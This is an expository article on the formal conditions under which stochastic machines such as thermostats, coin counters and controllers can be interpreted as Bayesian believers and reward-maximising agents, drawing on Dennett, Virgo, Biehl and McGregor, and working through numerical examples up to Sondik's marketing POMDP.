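# When a stochastic system can be interpreted as having beliefs and pursuing goals

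## What does it mean to interpret a system as believing and wanting?

A stochastic system takes in inputs, changes its internal state partly by chance, and produces outputs. Interpreting one as believing and wanting means explaining its outputs as choices based on beliefs about its surroundings and made in pursuit of a goal. People routinely explain each other's behavior this way, and often do the same for animals, chess programs and household appliances. Philosophers have disagreed about the practice since at least the 1950s. In roughly the last decade, a few researchers have begun trying to state the exact conditions under which such an interpretation fits a system's behavior, using probability theory and the theory of decisions under uncertainty.

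The thermostat is the standard simple example. One common type contains a two-metal strip that bends as the room cools, until it closes an electrical contact and the boiler fires. As the room warms, the strip straightens and breaks the contact. This is a complete account of the mechanism. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), also describes the thermostat as noticing that the room has fallen below 65 degrees, wanting it to be at 65, and closing the switch in the belief that this will warm the room. Both accounts predict the same movements of the switch, and the debate is about what, if anything, the second one adds.

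### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would have to return to physics if the clock were filled with liquid helium and could no longer work as designed. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act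 to further those desires in light of those beliefs. As a first rule for attributing beliefs, Dennett suggests including every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available.

Each step away from physics makes prediction faster but introduces occasional errors. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and every other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough pattern can work as a general-purpose computer, so some pattern could play chess. An observer could predict that pattern perfectly from the physical stance, by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who recognised that the pattern was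 playing chess could instead work out White's best move. Only the second method is feasible for a person, though it will sometimes fail because the program may play badly or stray debris may drift in and break the machinery.

This is also his answer to the objection that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a verbatim listing, even if no one has found that description. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would predict the system's behavior is a matter of fact.

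Without some such condition, the stance would apply to everything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern doesn't. The prediction is correct, but the interpretation is worthless because we already knew the lectern would stay still and chose the belief and desire to match.

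### Whether a thermostat is an agent

For Dennett, anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense. A thermostat therefore qualifies as a minimal case, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he then withdraws most of the content of these beliefs, because nothing in the device is specific to heat or boilers. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Lionel Levine (2026) gives a more damaging example in *Math for AI Safety*. If the thermostat's output is connected to an air conditioner, it will increase the cooling whenever the temperature drops, so its "desire" for 65 degrees depends entirely on how it is wired.

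Dennett concludes that belief comes in degrees. As a thermostat gains a camera that can detect shivering occupants, stored facts about geography and the means to buy its own fuel, the same mechanism could do fewer and fewer other jobs. Its states gradually come to be about a particular room and its heat, but there is no particular moment when it begins to have beliefs.

Bennett accepts most of this but would not count the thermostat as having beliefs and wants. His test, the unity condition, allows talk of beliefs and wants only where it groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may seek food in many different ways, after many different sights and smells, so that the episodes share only the fact that each time it does something likely to get it fed. A sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a trace of one particular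 chemical fails the test, because one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement and there is nothing left for wants to explain. The thermostat is much more like the sea creature, since a single sentence about a bending strip describes everything it does. But Bennett's test closely resembles Dennett's reason for dismissing the lectern, and Bennett grants that it too is a matter of degree. They differ mostly over where on the scale the word "belief" starts to apply.

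Researchers disagree about whether simple feedback devices are agents. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook counts them as agents, while the philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske held that a thermostat may behave in some ways like an agent without being one. They see the same disagreement in current disputes about large language models.

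Simon McGregor responds, in work that goes back to 2016, by studying only when a system behaves as if it were an agent. His definition needs a formal theory of rationality and a set of cognitive parameters, which are the particular beliefs and goals to which the theory applies. A system is an as-if agent with respect to that theory and those parameters if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that the theory recommends for those parameters. The thermostat qualifies under a theory that recommends whatever brings the room closest to a target, given a target of 65 degrees and the belief that the boiler heats the room. The definition leaves open whether a "true" agent needs some further property, so a sceptic about thermostats can accept it and may still want to know in what sense the thermostat behaves like an agent. Under this definition, one can't say whether a system is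 an agent without naming the theory and the parameters.

### The formal vocabulary

Comparing behaviour with a theory of rationality requires exact descriptions of both. A *probability distribution* gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For example, an open window might have probability 0.3 and a shut one 0.7. A *Markov kernel* is a rule that gives a distribution over one set for each member of another set. An example is the rule that rain has probability 0.6 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry day. This rule doesn't specify how likely today is to be wet.

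*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines a *machine* as a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a kernel that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the input. The definition doesn't include outputs or the machine's surroundings. For example, a thermostat with a sticky switch has the states "on" and "off" and the inputs "cold" and "warm". A cold reading turns an "off" switch on with probability 0.95, a warm reading turns an "on" switch off with probability 0.95, and otherwise the switch stays where it is.

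A *policy* instead describes the system's outward behavior, giving the probability of each action after every possible history of inputs and actions. Suppose the sticky thermostat starts in "off" and heats whenever its switch is on. Under its policy, if it failed to heat after one cold reading, it heats after the next cold reading with probability 0.95; if it did heat after the first, the probability is 1.

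The beliefs are about a *hidden state*, something that affects the system's inputs but that the system does not observe directly. Suppose a heating controller has a sensor beside a window, and the hidden state is whether the window is open. The controller needs a *model*, a rule for how the window changes and how it affects the readings. Suppose the window stays as it is from one reading to the next with probability 0.9, and the sensor reads "cold" with probability 0.9 if the window is open and 0.3 if it is shut. The model can be wrong, as in Levine's example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the drop-off point.

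*Bayes' rule* tells a reasoner how to revise a belief when a reading arrives:

P(hidden state | reading) = P(reading | hidden state) × P(hidden state) ÷ P(reading)

The vertical bar means "given". *Bayesian filtering* applies the rule again and again to a hidden state that may itself be changing, and Levine sets it out as a recursion of two steps. Let the controller begin with a belief of 0.25 that the window is open. The prediction step allows for change since the last reading. The window is open now if it was open and stayed open, or was shut and has opened:

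0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30

Then the sensor reads "cold". An open window together with a cold reading had probability 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, and a shut window together with a cold reading had probability 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21. The new belief that the window is open is the share of the first in the total:

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21) = 0.5625

A warm reading would have lowered the belief to about 0.06. Either way, the new number becomes the starting point for the next round, and the controller can discard the reading.

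A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds choices to filtering. It is a decision problem with hidden states, observations, actions that may change the hidden state, and a reward that depends on the state and the action. An *optimal policy* is one that earns the highest expected total reward. Suppose heating reduces the controller's reward by 1, a comfortable room adds 3, and heating makes the room comfortable only if the window is shut. The expected reward from heating is then 3 times the probability that the window is shut, minus 1, and the reward from doing nothing is 0. Since heating does not move the window or alter the readings, the optimal policy chooses the action with the higher expected reward each time. After the first cold reading, the window is shut with probability 0.4375, so the expected reward from heating is about 0.31 and the controller should heat.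 A second cold reading raises the belief in an open window to about 0.79, so the expected reward from heating falls to about −0.36 and the controller should leave the boiler off. Both readings are cold, but the best action changes because the controller's belief about the window has changed.

### Existence, uniqueness and usefulness

Interpreting a system means starting from its behaviour and asking whether beliefs and goals can explain it, the reverse of an engineer's task of deriving behaviour from beliefs and rewards. For example, an observer who knows nothing about a box's design might see it heat after one cold reading and stop after a second one, and ask what beliefs and goals, if any, would explain this.

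An interpretation of the box exists here, since the beliefs about the window and the rewards just given recommend exactly those two actions. But an interpretation is easy to find. If an observer attributes to the box a reward of zero for every outcome, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. This is a *trivial interpretation*, which is formally valid but explains nothing, like attributing to the lectern a love of its location.

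This interpretation is not unique. The calculation would recommend the same two actions if a comfortable room were worth 4 units instead of 3. So would an interpretation that leaves out the window and supposes that the box likes to alternate. More observations might rule out some of these candidates, but Dennett argues that two very different interpretations can survive indefinitely. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who use different accounts of a woman's beliefs and desires to predict her behaviour. Their predictions usually agree but differ on some important occasions, and each observer attributes their own errors to noise. If both predict well over the long run, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one account right about her beliefs and the other wrong.

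*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes between whether it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy gives reasons to speak of a program's beliefs even when its complete listing is available and simulation could in principle answer every question about it. The program's current state may be impossible to observe, the simulation may be a billion times too slow, and a programmer may find a fault sooner by asking which false belief would produce it.

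Philosophers disagree about whether an interpretation's truth is separate from its usefulness. Dennett thinks that once an interpretation predicts behaviour well enough, there is no further question of whether it is true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern visible in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain, so a very useful interpretation could still be false. The mathematics does not resolve this disagreement. McGregor and colleagues say their framework identifies which attributions are consistent but cannot rank them, and they suspect that a ranking will have to account for limits on memory and computation.

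### Internal states and outward behaviour

Fodor's position also depends on what the observer is allowed to look at. Two thermostats can have the same policy, switching the boiler by exactly the same rule, and still be very different machines. For example, one might contain only a switch, while the other also contains a chip that records every reading since installation, although nothing ever uses the record.

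McGregor and colleagues interpret only the policy, so any beliefs and goals they can attribute to one device, they can also attribute to the other. Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials. Virgo and colleagues interpret internal states. They look for an *interpretation map*, which assigns a belief to each state of the machine, and require every change of state to match the belief update given by Bayes' rule. By that standard, the thermostat with the chip can have an elaborate belief about the window, because its record contains everything needed to compute one, even though that belief doesn't affect when the boiler comes on.

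## When do internal states count as Bayesian beliefs?

A thermostat that records every reading is an easy case, but most machines store far less. A counter or a two-position switch discards nearly everything about its past. Whether the state that remains counts as a belief depends on how it changes when the next input arrives. Virgo and colleagues express this requirement as one equation.

### The consistency equation

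A machine provides only its rule for moving from state to state, so an observer who wants to interpret it as having beliefs must supply an interpretation map and a model. The interpretation map gives B(h | y), the probability that the belief attached to internal state y assigns to hidden state h. This probability is part of the belief's content and does not describe chance inside the machine. The model gives M(s, h′ | h), the probability that hidden state h produces input s and changes to h′.

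Anyone who held the belief attached to y and trusted the model could calculate what to expect next:

J(s, h′ | y) = the sum, over every h, of B(h | y) × M(s, h′ | h)

P(s | y) = the sum, over every h′, of J(s, h′ | y)

Here J is the believed probability that the next input will be s and the next hidden state h′, and P is the believed probability of the input alone. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine has some chance of moving from y to y′ on input s, the following holds for every h′:

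J(s, h′ | y) = P(s | y) × B(h′ | y′)

Dividing both sides by P(s | y), assuming it isn't zero, shows that this is Bayes' rule. The left side becomes the probability of h′ given s, and the right side is the belief attached to the new state. So the new state's belief must be exactly the one a Bayesian would reach from the old state's belief. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) draws this requirement as a square with two routes round it. On one route, the machine moves to its new state and we look up the belief attached to that state. On the other, we look up the old belief and apply Bayes' rule. Both routes must end at the same distribution.

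The heating controller passes this test if it stores its belief about the window as a number. In the earlier calculation, J was 0.27 for a cold reading with an open window and P(cold) was 0.48. A cold reading must therefore move the controller from the state that stores 0.25 to the one that stores 0.27/0.48 = 0.5625. If it moved to a state that stores 0.6 instead, this interpretation would fail.

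The equation covers only one step at a time. In a deterministic machine, the current state and the input determine the next state. Virgo and colleagues prove that if such a machine satisfies the equation, its belief after any sequence of inputs that the model allows is the one a reasoner would reach by conditioning the original belief on the whole sequence at once. They expect the same to be true of machines whose state changes are partly random.

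### Two interpretations of a coin counter

Statisticians have long used a special case of the consistency equation, the *conjugate prior*. This is a family of distributions in which updating any member on new data by Bayes' rule gives another member, so only the few numbers that identify the current member need to be stored. If the machine is deterministic and the hidden state never changes, the consistency equation becomes the definition of a conjugate prior, with the stored numbers as the machine's state.

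The simplest example is a machine that counts. Its inputs are +1 and −1, and its state is a pair (i, j). An input of +1 raises i by one and an input of −1 raises j by one. Suppose the inputs are flips of a coin whose chance of landing +1 is some unknown number h. Attach to the state (i, j) the distribution Beta(i, j), a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height at h is proportional to

h^(i−1) × (1 − h)^(j−1)

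At (1, 1) the curve is flat, so every bias is equally plausible. When +1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the height at each h by h, the chance of +1. This raises the first exponent by one and gives Beta(i + 1, j). Similarly, −1 multiplies the height by 1 − h and gives Beta(i, j + 1). These are the distributions attached to the states the machine enters, so the interpretation is consistent. The believed chance that the next input is +1 is the mean of the curve, i ÷ (i + j). Starting from (1, 1), the inputs +1, +1, −1 lead to (3, 2), with a mean of 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

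The same machine also supports a quite different belief. Suppose there are only two possible coins, one that lands +1 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time, and that they are equally likely at (1, 1). Each +1 is three times as probable with the 75% coin, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 3, and each −1 divides the odds by 3. All that matters is the difference k = i − j. The odds are 3^k to 1, and the probability of the 75% coin is

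1 ÷ (1 + 3^−k)

At (3, 2) the difference is 1, so this probability is 0.75. The believed chance of +1 next is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. (The formulas printed in the appendix of the 2021 paper contain slips: one exchanges the two exponents of the coin model, and the other gives the two coins probabilities that add up to a half.)

| State | Inputs since (1, 1) | Chance of +1 next, if the bias is unknown | Belief in the 75% coin, if there are two coins | Chance of +1 next, if there are two coins |
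|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | +1, +1 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| (3, 2) | +1, +1, −1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| (101, 100) | 100 of +1, 99 of −1 | 0.502 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

At (3, 2) the two interpretations give nearly the same prediction for the next flip, but they differ widely after 199 flips with the same surplus of one +1. By then, someone who thinks any bias is possible would be confident that the coin is close to fair. Someone who ruled out fair coins in advance would still lean towards the 75% coin, because a surplus of one +1 is equally strong evidence between their two possible coins however many flips produced it. The machine does the same counting under both interpretations, so nothing inside it favours either.

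A simpler machine that stores only k can support the two-coin belief but not the unknown-bias one. An input of +1 followed by −1 returns the machine to its starting k, so its belief must also return to where it started. Over those two inputs, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each bias h by h × (1 − h). This leaves the belief unchanged only if h × (1 − h) is the same for every bias under consideration, which limits them to a pair such as 75% and 25%, or 90% and 10%. So the information a machine discards restricts what it can have beliefs about. Many interpretations are still consistent, because any such pair works. At k = 1, the belief in the more favourable coin is 0.75 with the first pair and 0.9 with the second.

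The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects, extends the conjugate-prior approach from a fixed hidden state to one that moves. Suppose the belief about an object's position is a bell curve with mean 10 and variance 3. Random drift adds 1 to the variance, making it 4, and then a sensor with an error variance of 4 measures the position as 14. Since the prediction and the sensor are equally reliable, the new mean is halfway between them, at 12, and the variance falls to 2. The filter only needs to store the mean and variance, because Bayes' rule always turns one bell curve into another here.

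Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, shows what these examples have in common. For any model of a hidden process, there is an ideal belief machine whose states are all the probability distributions over the hidden states, and which changes state by Bayesian updating. An interpretation matches each state of the actual machine to a state of the ideal one, so that the two machines' states still match after every update. The Kalman filter's states, for instance, match only the bell curves.

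The ideal machine is related to determinisation, a standard construction in computer science. Determinisation takes an automaton that may have several possible next states and builds a second, deterministic automaton that tracks the set of states the original might be in. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (2026) obtains the ideal machine from a general form of this construction, although the usual way of applying it to machines with random outputs gives a different machine. Both the second automaton and the ideal machine track uncertainty about the system under observation, but their own updates are not random.

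### What randomness does to beliefs

Real devices do move partly at random, and the definition of Virgo and colleagues allows for this. Let T(y′ | y, s) be the probability that the machine moves from y to y′ on input s. In full, the consistency equation for a machine with discrete states is

J(s, h′ | y) × T(y′ | y, s) = P(s | y) × T(y′ | y, s) × B(h′ | y′)

If T is zero, both sides are zero and the equation holds whatever the beliefs are. If T is greater than zero, it cancels, which leaves the equation given earlier. Which interpretations are consistent therefore depends only on which of the machine's moves are possible. A move with a probability of one in a billion imposes the same condition as one with a probability of 0.95.

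The thermostat with the sticky switch shows how much this matters, but it helps to start with a perfect switch, which is on after every cold reading and off after every warm one. Suppose the room is either cold or warm, changes with probability 0.1 between readings, and the readings are always right. Then we can interpret "on" as certainty that the room is cold and "off" as certainty that it is warm. When the switch is off, this interpretation assigns probability 0.1 to the next reading being cold. After a cold reading, Bayes' rule requires certainty that the room is cold, which is the belief assigned to "on". The other three cases work the same way.

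If the switch sticks 5% of the time, as before, a cold reading may leave it off. Bayes' rule allows only one belief after a cold reading, and the switch may then be on or off, so the thermostat can no longer have a different belief in each position. Reducing the chance of sticking would not change this unless it fell to zero.

In general, if one input can lead from one state to several others, all of those others must carry the same belief, provided the beliefs at the starting state give that input a probability above zero. The strongest negative result in the 2021 paper follows from this rule. Consider a machine with finitely many states and inputs in which every input can lead from any state to any other. At any given state, the believed probabilities of the possible inputs add up to 1, so at least one input has a probability above zero. That input can lead anywhere, so every state must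 carry the same belief. Such a machine therefore has only trivial interpretations, in which its state makes no difference to what it believes.

Many physical devices fit this description when examined closely. Suppose a chip stores the two counts i and j in a few dozen bits of memory, and a stray particle could flip any bit at any step. Then any pattern of bits could turn into any other, so under the exact definition the chip cannot have beliefs about the coin, even if no bit is likely to flip within the lifetime of the universe.

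A system with noisy internal states can count as having beliefs only if the beliefs don't depend on the noise. A counter with an indicator light that flickers at random still counts as having beliefs about the coin, because two states that differ only in the light can share a belief. One response to the chip is therefore to describe it as a program that counts and leave out the particles. The 2025 paper on regulators suggests that such interpretations probably belong to the level of software, not the microscopic level. This is a natural choice, but it makes beliefs depend on how the observer describes the device, because the chip has many non-trivial interpretations under a slightly simplified description and none under a more accurate one.

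### Inputs that the beliefs rule out

The proviso about the starting state's beliefs leaves open what happens when an input has a probability of zero under those beliefs. Virgo and colleagues call such an input *subjectively impossible* in that state. It may still arrive, because the beliefs can be wrong. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. The consistency equation reduces to 0 = 0, because J and P are both zero, so it permits any new belief.

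One example is a machine with three states. The hidden state is either h1 or h2 and never changes. In the model, h1 always produces the input s1 and h2 always produces s2. State y0 stands for even odds, y1 for certainty of h1 and y2 for certainty of h2. From y0, the input s1 leads to y1 and s2 leads to y2. In y1, another s1 correctly changes nothing, because the belief is already certain. But if s2 arrives in y1, the machine may move at random and the interpretation remains consistent. The machine has a non-trivial interpretation despite its random moves because they occur only after inputs that its beliefs exclude.

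The interpretation depends on assuming that the input always identifies the hidden state correctly. If the input were correct only 99% of the time, one s1 would raise the belief in h1 from 0.5 to 0.99, and a second would raise it to about 0.9999. The machine is in y1 after both inputs, so y1 would have to represent two different beliefs.

The same gap gives the sticky thermostat a non-trivial interpretation after all, though a strange one. Let "off" stand for certainty that the room is warm and always will be, and "on" for certainty that it is cold and always will be. The switch stays "off" after a warm reading and "on" after a cold one. It can move only after a reading that its current belief rules out, so the sticking never conflicts with the equation. Under this interpretation, the thermostat is always certain and may switch to the opposite certainty when a reading contradicts its belief,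 which is not what people usually mean by tracking the temperature.

Virgo and colleagues describe their rule as the weakest assumption they could have made, and list several ways to tighten it. The belief could be undefined after an impossible input, so that some of the machine's states represent no belief. A further condition could require the belief to stay meaningful. Or the definition could exclude interpretations that contain impossible inputs, which would rule out both the three-state example and the dogmatic thermostat. Virgo's later work resembles the first option, since it specifies the update only for observations that have nonzero probability under the current belief. None of these changes would make the fully noisy machine's states count as Bayesian beliefs, because the proof that they don't uses only an input that the beliefs allow.

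### Consistent and false

The definition does not refer to the actual source of the inputs, so an observer can test whether an interpretation is consistent by measuring how the machine responds to each input, without knowing what produces those inputs in ordinary use. Virgo and colleagues left the source out deliberately, because a person can reason correctly from a mistaken picture of the world, and a system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another.

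Suppose the coin counter receives inputs that strictly alternate between +1 and −1. After 100 inputs, it is in state (51, 51). Under the unknown-bias interpretation, it now believes that the coin lands +1 about half the time, give or take 0.05. Each update was correct, and further inputs will only narrow the curve around 0.5. But anyone who watched the sequence could predict the next input with near certainty, while the counter's beliefs will always give it close to even odds, because its model treats the flips as independent and its state does not record their order.

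The two-coin interpretation does worse on this sequence. After every +1 the difference is 1, so the belief assigns probability 0.625 to another +1, but the next value is always −1. The belief then returns to even odds, and the error repeats forever. Consistency doesn't require the system to learn from this error, because the model contains only two possible coins and updates can only shift probability between them.

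The definition also doesn't require a belief to be based on evidence. A counter that starts in state (3, 2) has the same belief as one that started in (1, 1) and has counted three flips. A belief can also change in step with the world without responding to it. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) construct interpretations of controllers in which the belief follows a changing hidden state, but the inputs don't affect the belief. Similarly, a clock's hands can represent a belief about the sun's position. This belief is usually accurate, but the clock would keep running in the same way if the sun stopped.

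Virgo and colleagues leave open whether facts from outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for, could settle which interpretation is right. The consistency equation would not help settle this, because it does not distinguish between a clock, a misled counter and a well-placed sensor.

### When the updates are only roughly right

Requiring exact updating is also too strict for noise-free machines with limited memory. In the heating controller's model of the window, for example, repeated cold readings push the belief that the window is open towards a limit of about 0.95 without ever reaching it, so the controller needs a new state after each reading. Starting exactly at the limit would avoid this only until a warm reading moved the belief away. A machine with finitely many states therefore cannot match this model exactly, though storing the belief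 to two decimal places would be accurate enough for any household.

Virgo and colleagues (2021) thought that approximate reasoning should have its own consistency equation, but left it to future work. The 2025 paper on regulators loosens the rule by replacing probabilities with sets and allowing forgetting. A belief lists the hidden states that are still possible, and it may include states that the evidence rules out, but it may not omit any that the evidence leaves open. For example, if the evidence narrows the possibilities from four rooms to two, the new belief may still list three or four rooms, as long as it includes those two. The drawback is that a belief that always lists every state satisfies the rule automatically. So far, the result also covers only deterministic machines.

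To take probabilities into account, one would have to measure how far the machine's new belief is from the correct one. For the thermostat that sticks 5% of the time, a natural measure is the average error. If the switch is in "off" and a cold reading arrives, the correct belief is certainty that the room is cold. The switch ends up with that belief with probability 0.95 and the opposite one with probability 0.05, so its probability for a cold room is off by 0.05 on average. If it stuck once in a million readings, the average error would be one millionth. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that a more reliable switch is a better record of the temperature. The measure also depends on the transition probabilities, which did not matter under the exact equation.

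But the result depends on the measure. One standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes how one theory of the brain uses this divergence to compare an approximate belief with the exact one. The divergence is infinite whenever the approximate belief gives some probability to a possibility that the exact belief rules out, so even a one-in-a-million chance of sticking makes the average error infinite. Attaching a less confident belief to "off" would not help if that belief still gave a warm room some probability.

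Control theory has worked out in more detail how much accuracy a system loses when its memory is limited. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (Kim, 2026) compares the belief based on a system's whole history with the belief based on only its most recent observations and actions. If two reasoners who start with different beliefs and receive the same inputs come to agree at an exponential rate on average, then the error from cutting off the history also shrinks exponentially as the memory gets longer. Kim found roughly this decline for linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the errors can be calculated exactly. The memory may need to include actions as well as observations, because actions also move the hidden state.

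The window model illustrates forgetting. If one reasoner starts with a belief of 0.25 that the window is open and another starts with 0.9, three cold readings reduce the gap between them from 0.65 to 0.37, then 0.16, then 0.06. A machine with eight states, one for each possible sequence of the last three readings, could therefore come close to the right belief after a run of cold readings, whatever happened earlier. Kim's bound is an average over the histories a system actually encounters, so it permits large errors in rare ones. It also assumes a given model, but someone interpreting an unfamiliar machine has to choose the model too, and more models will fit if they tolerate more error.

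A still cruder memory would keep only a single best guess, with no probabilities. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, study controllers that treat such a guess as certain. They prove that if rewards and dynamics change smoothly with the hidden state, the resulting loss is bounded, and the bound is small when the guess is usually close to the truth. When the guess is less reliable, the controller can choose the wrong action. In the window example, the best guess is "open" after one cold reading and also after two, but with the rewards used earlier the controller should heat after the first and not after the second. A controller that kept only the guess and treated it as certain would leave the boiler off both times. Bozkurt and colleagues also describe a system that can give up a little reward to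 observe the hidden state before acting. A controller that treats its guess as certain will never do this, because it has no record of how uncertain the guess is.

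## When can a system's actions be interpreted as maximising a reward?

The coin counter updates its beliefs correctly but never acts on them, so it has no actions for a goal to explain. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the consistency requirement to systems that act. They start with a *stochastic Moore machine*, whose state may change partly at random but whose output is fixed by its current state. The sticky thermostat is one, since it heats exactly when its switch is on.

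To interpret such a machine as pursuing a goal, an observer proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map. The machine must then meet two conditions. Its beliefs must satisfy the consistency equation, with its outputs treated as actions that may affect the hidden state. In every internal state, its output must also be the optimal action for the belief the map assigns to that state. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent, so the machine alone is not an agent, and pairing it with a different POMDP would give a different agent.

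### Beliefs and values

The model now has to include the action. Let M(s, h′ | h, a) be the probability that hidden state h, under action a, produces input s and changes to h′. Someone with belief b who takes action a and receives input s should move to the belief

b′(h′) = (the sum, over every h, of M(s, h′ | h, a) × b(h)) ÷ P(s | b, a)

Here P(s | b, a) is the believed probability of the input, which is the numerator summed over every h′. The same input can justify different beliefs after different actions. For example, a warm reading is weaker evidence that the window is shut if the boiler has just been running.

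Choosing the action is harder, because an action can be worth taking for several reasons. Kaelbling et al. (1998) describe a robot that can stop to ask questions, which delays it but tells it more about where it is. They explain that an optimal choice weighs the information an action provides against its immediate reward and its effect on the world. The *Bellman equation* puts all of this on one scale:

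V(b) = the largest value, over every action a, of

R(b, a) + γ × (the sum, over every s, of P(s | b, a) × V(b′))

V(b) is the expected total reward from belief b onwards if every choice is optimal. R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a, averaged over the hidden states using the probabilities that b assigns to them. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The optimal action is the one that gives the largest value.

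V appears on both sides because the value of a belief depends on the values of the beliefs that may follow it. One can find V by starting with a guess, substituting it into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ.

This calculation assumes that the reasoner will keep updating correctly. The second condition alone does not guarantee this, because it compares one output with one belief at a time. A machine that met only this condition could choose the right action for its present belief and then update so badly that the plan behind the action failed. Biehl and Virgo's Proposition 1 rules this out by showing that, after any input the machine's beliefs allow, the belief attached to the new state is exactly the b′ used in the Bellman equation.

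The proof starts from the consistency equation, which amounts to Bayes' rule with the machine's output in place of a. That output is the optimal action by the second condition, so the two updates are the same. Under the model, the machine therefore does as well as an ideal reasoner that stores whole probability distributions, even if its states are only bit patterns or the positions of gears.

### Sondik's example

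Biehl and Virgo prove that such machines exist by building one from a problem that the operations researcher Edward Sondik solved in his 1970s paper *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. The problem has two hidden states, two actions and two inputs. Hansen presents it as a marketing problem in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*. Customers either prefer a company's brand (hidden state 1) or don't (hidden state 2). The company can market a luxury version of its product (action 1) or a standard one (action 2), and it sees only whether customers buy (input 1) or not (input 2). The discount factor is 0.9.

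| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that hidden state 1 stays at 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that hidden state 2 changes to 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of input 1 if the new hidden state is 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of input 1 if the new hidden state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward in hidden state 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Reward in hidden state 2 | 4 | 3 |

(These numbers correct the table in Biehl and Virgo's appendix. Sondik's problem is to minimise costs, and the appendix lists the costs as rewards without changing their signs. It also has 0.2 where Hansen has 0.8. With the signs corrected, the luxury version loses money when customers already prefer the brand, which makes a poor marketing story but doesn't affect the mathematics.)

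The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. When m is 0.1188 or more, it changes as follows:

after input 1: m′ = 9/5 − 72 ÷ (5m + 60)

after input 2: m′ = −1/5 − 12 ÷ (5m − 40)

These formulas contain no customers, brands or profits. The interpretation map treats m as the believed probability of hidden state 1, and one can test that reading at any value of m. At m = 0.5 the machine outputs action 2. According to the table, the probability that the next hidden state is 1 is then

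0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45

Input 1 together with hidden state 1 has probability 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, and input 1 together with hidden state 2 has probability 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. After input 1, Bayes' rule therefore gives 0.405 ÷ 0.625 = 0.648. After input 2 it gives 0.045 ÷ 0.375 = 0.12. The machine's own formulas give

9/5 − 72 ÷ 62.5 = 0.648

−1/5 + 12 ÷ 37.5 = 0.12

so this step passes the first condition. For the second condition, one has to solve the Bellman equation, which gives these expected rewards for each action if all later choices are optimal:

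| m | Action | Reward now | Later rewards, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.60 | 14.88 | 18.48 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2.85 | 15.25 | 18.10 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 2.80 | 14.79 | 17.59 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 2.55 | 15.21 | 17.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.00 | 14.48 | 14.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.50 | 15.08 | 16.58 |

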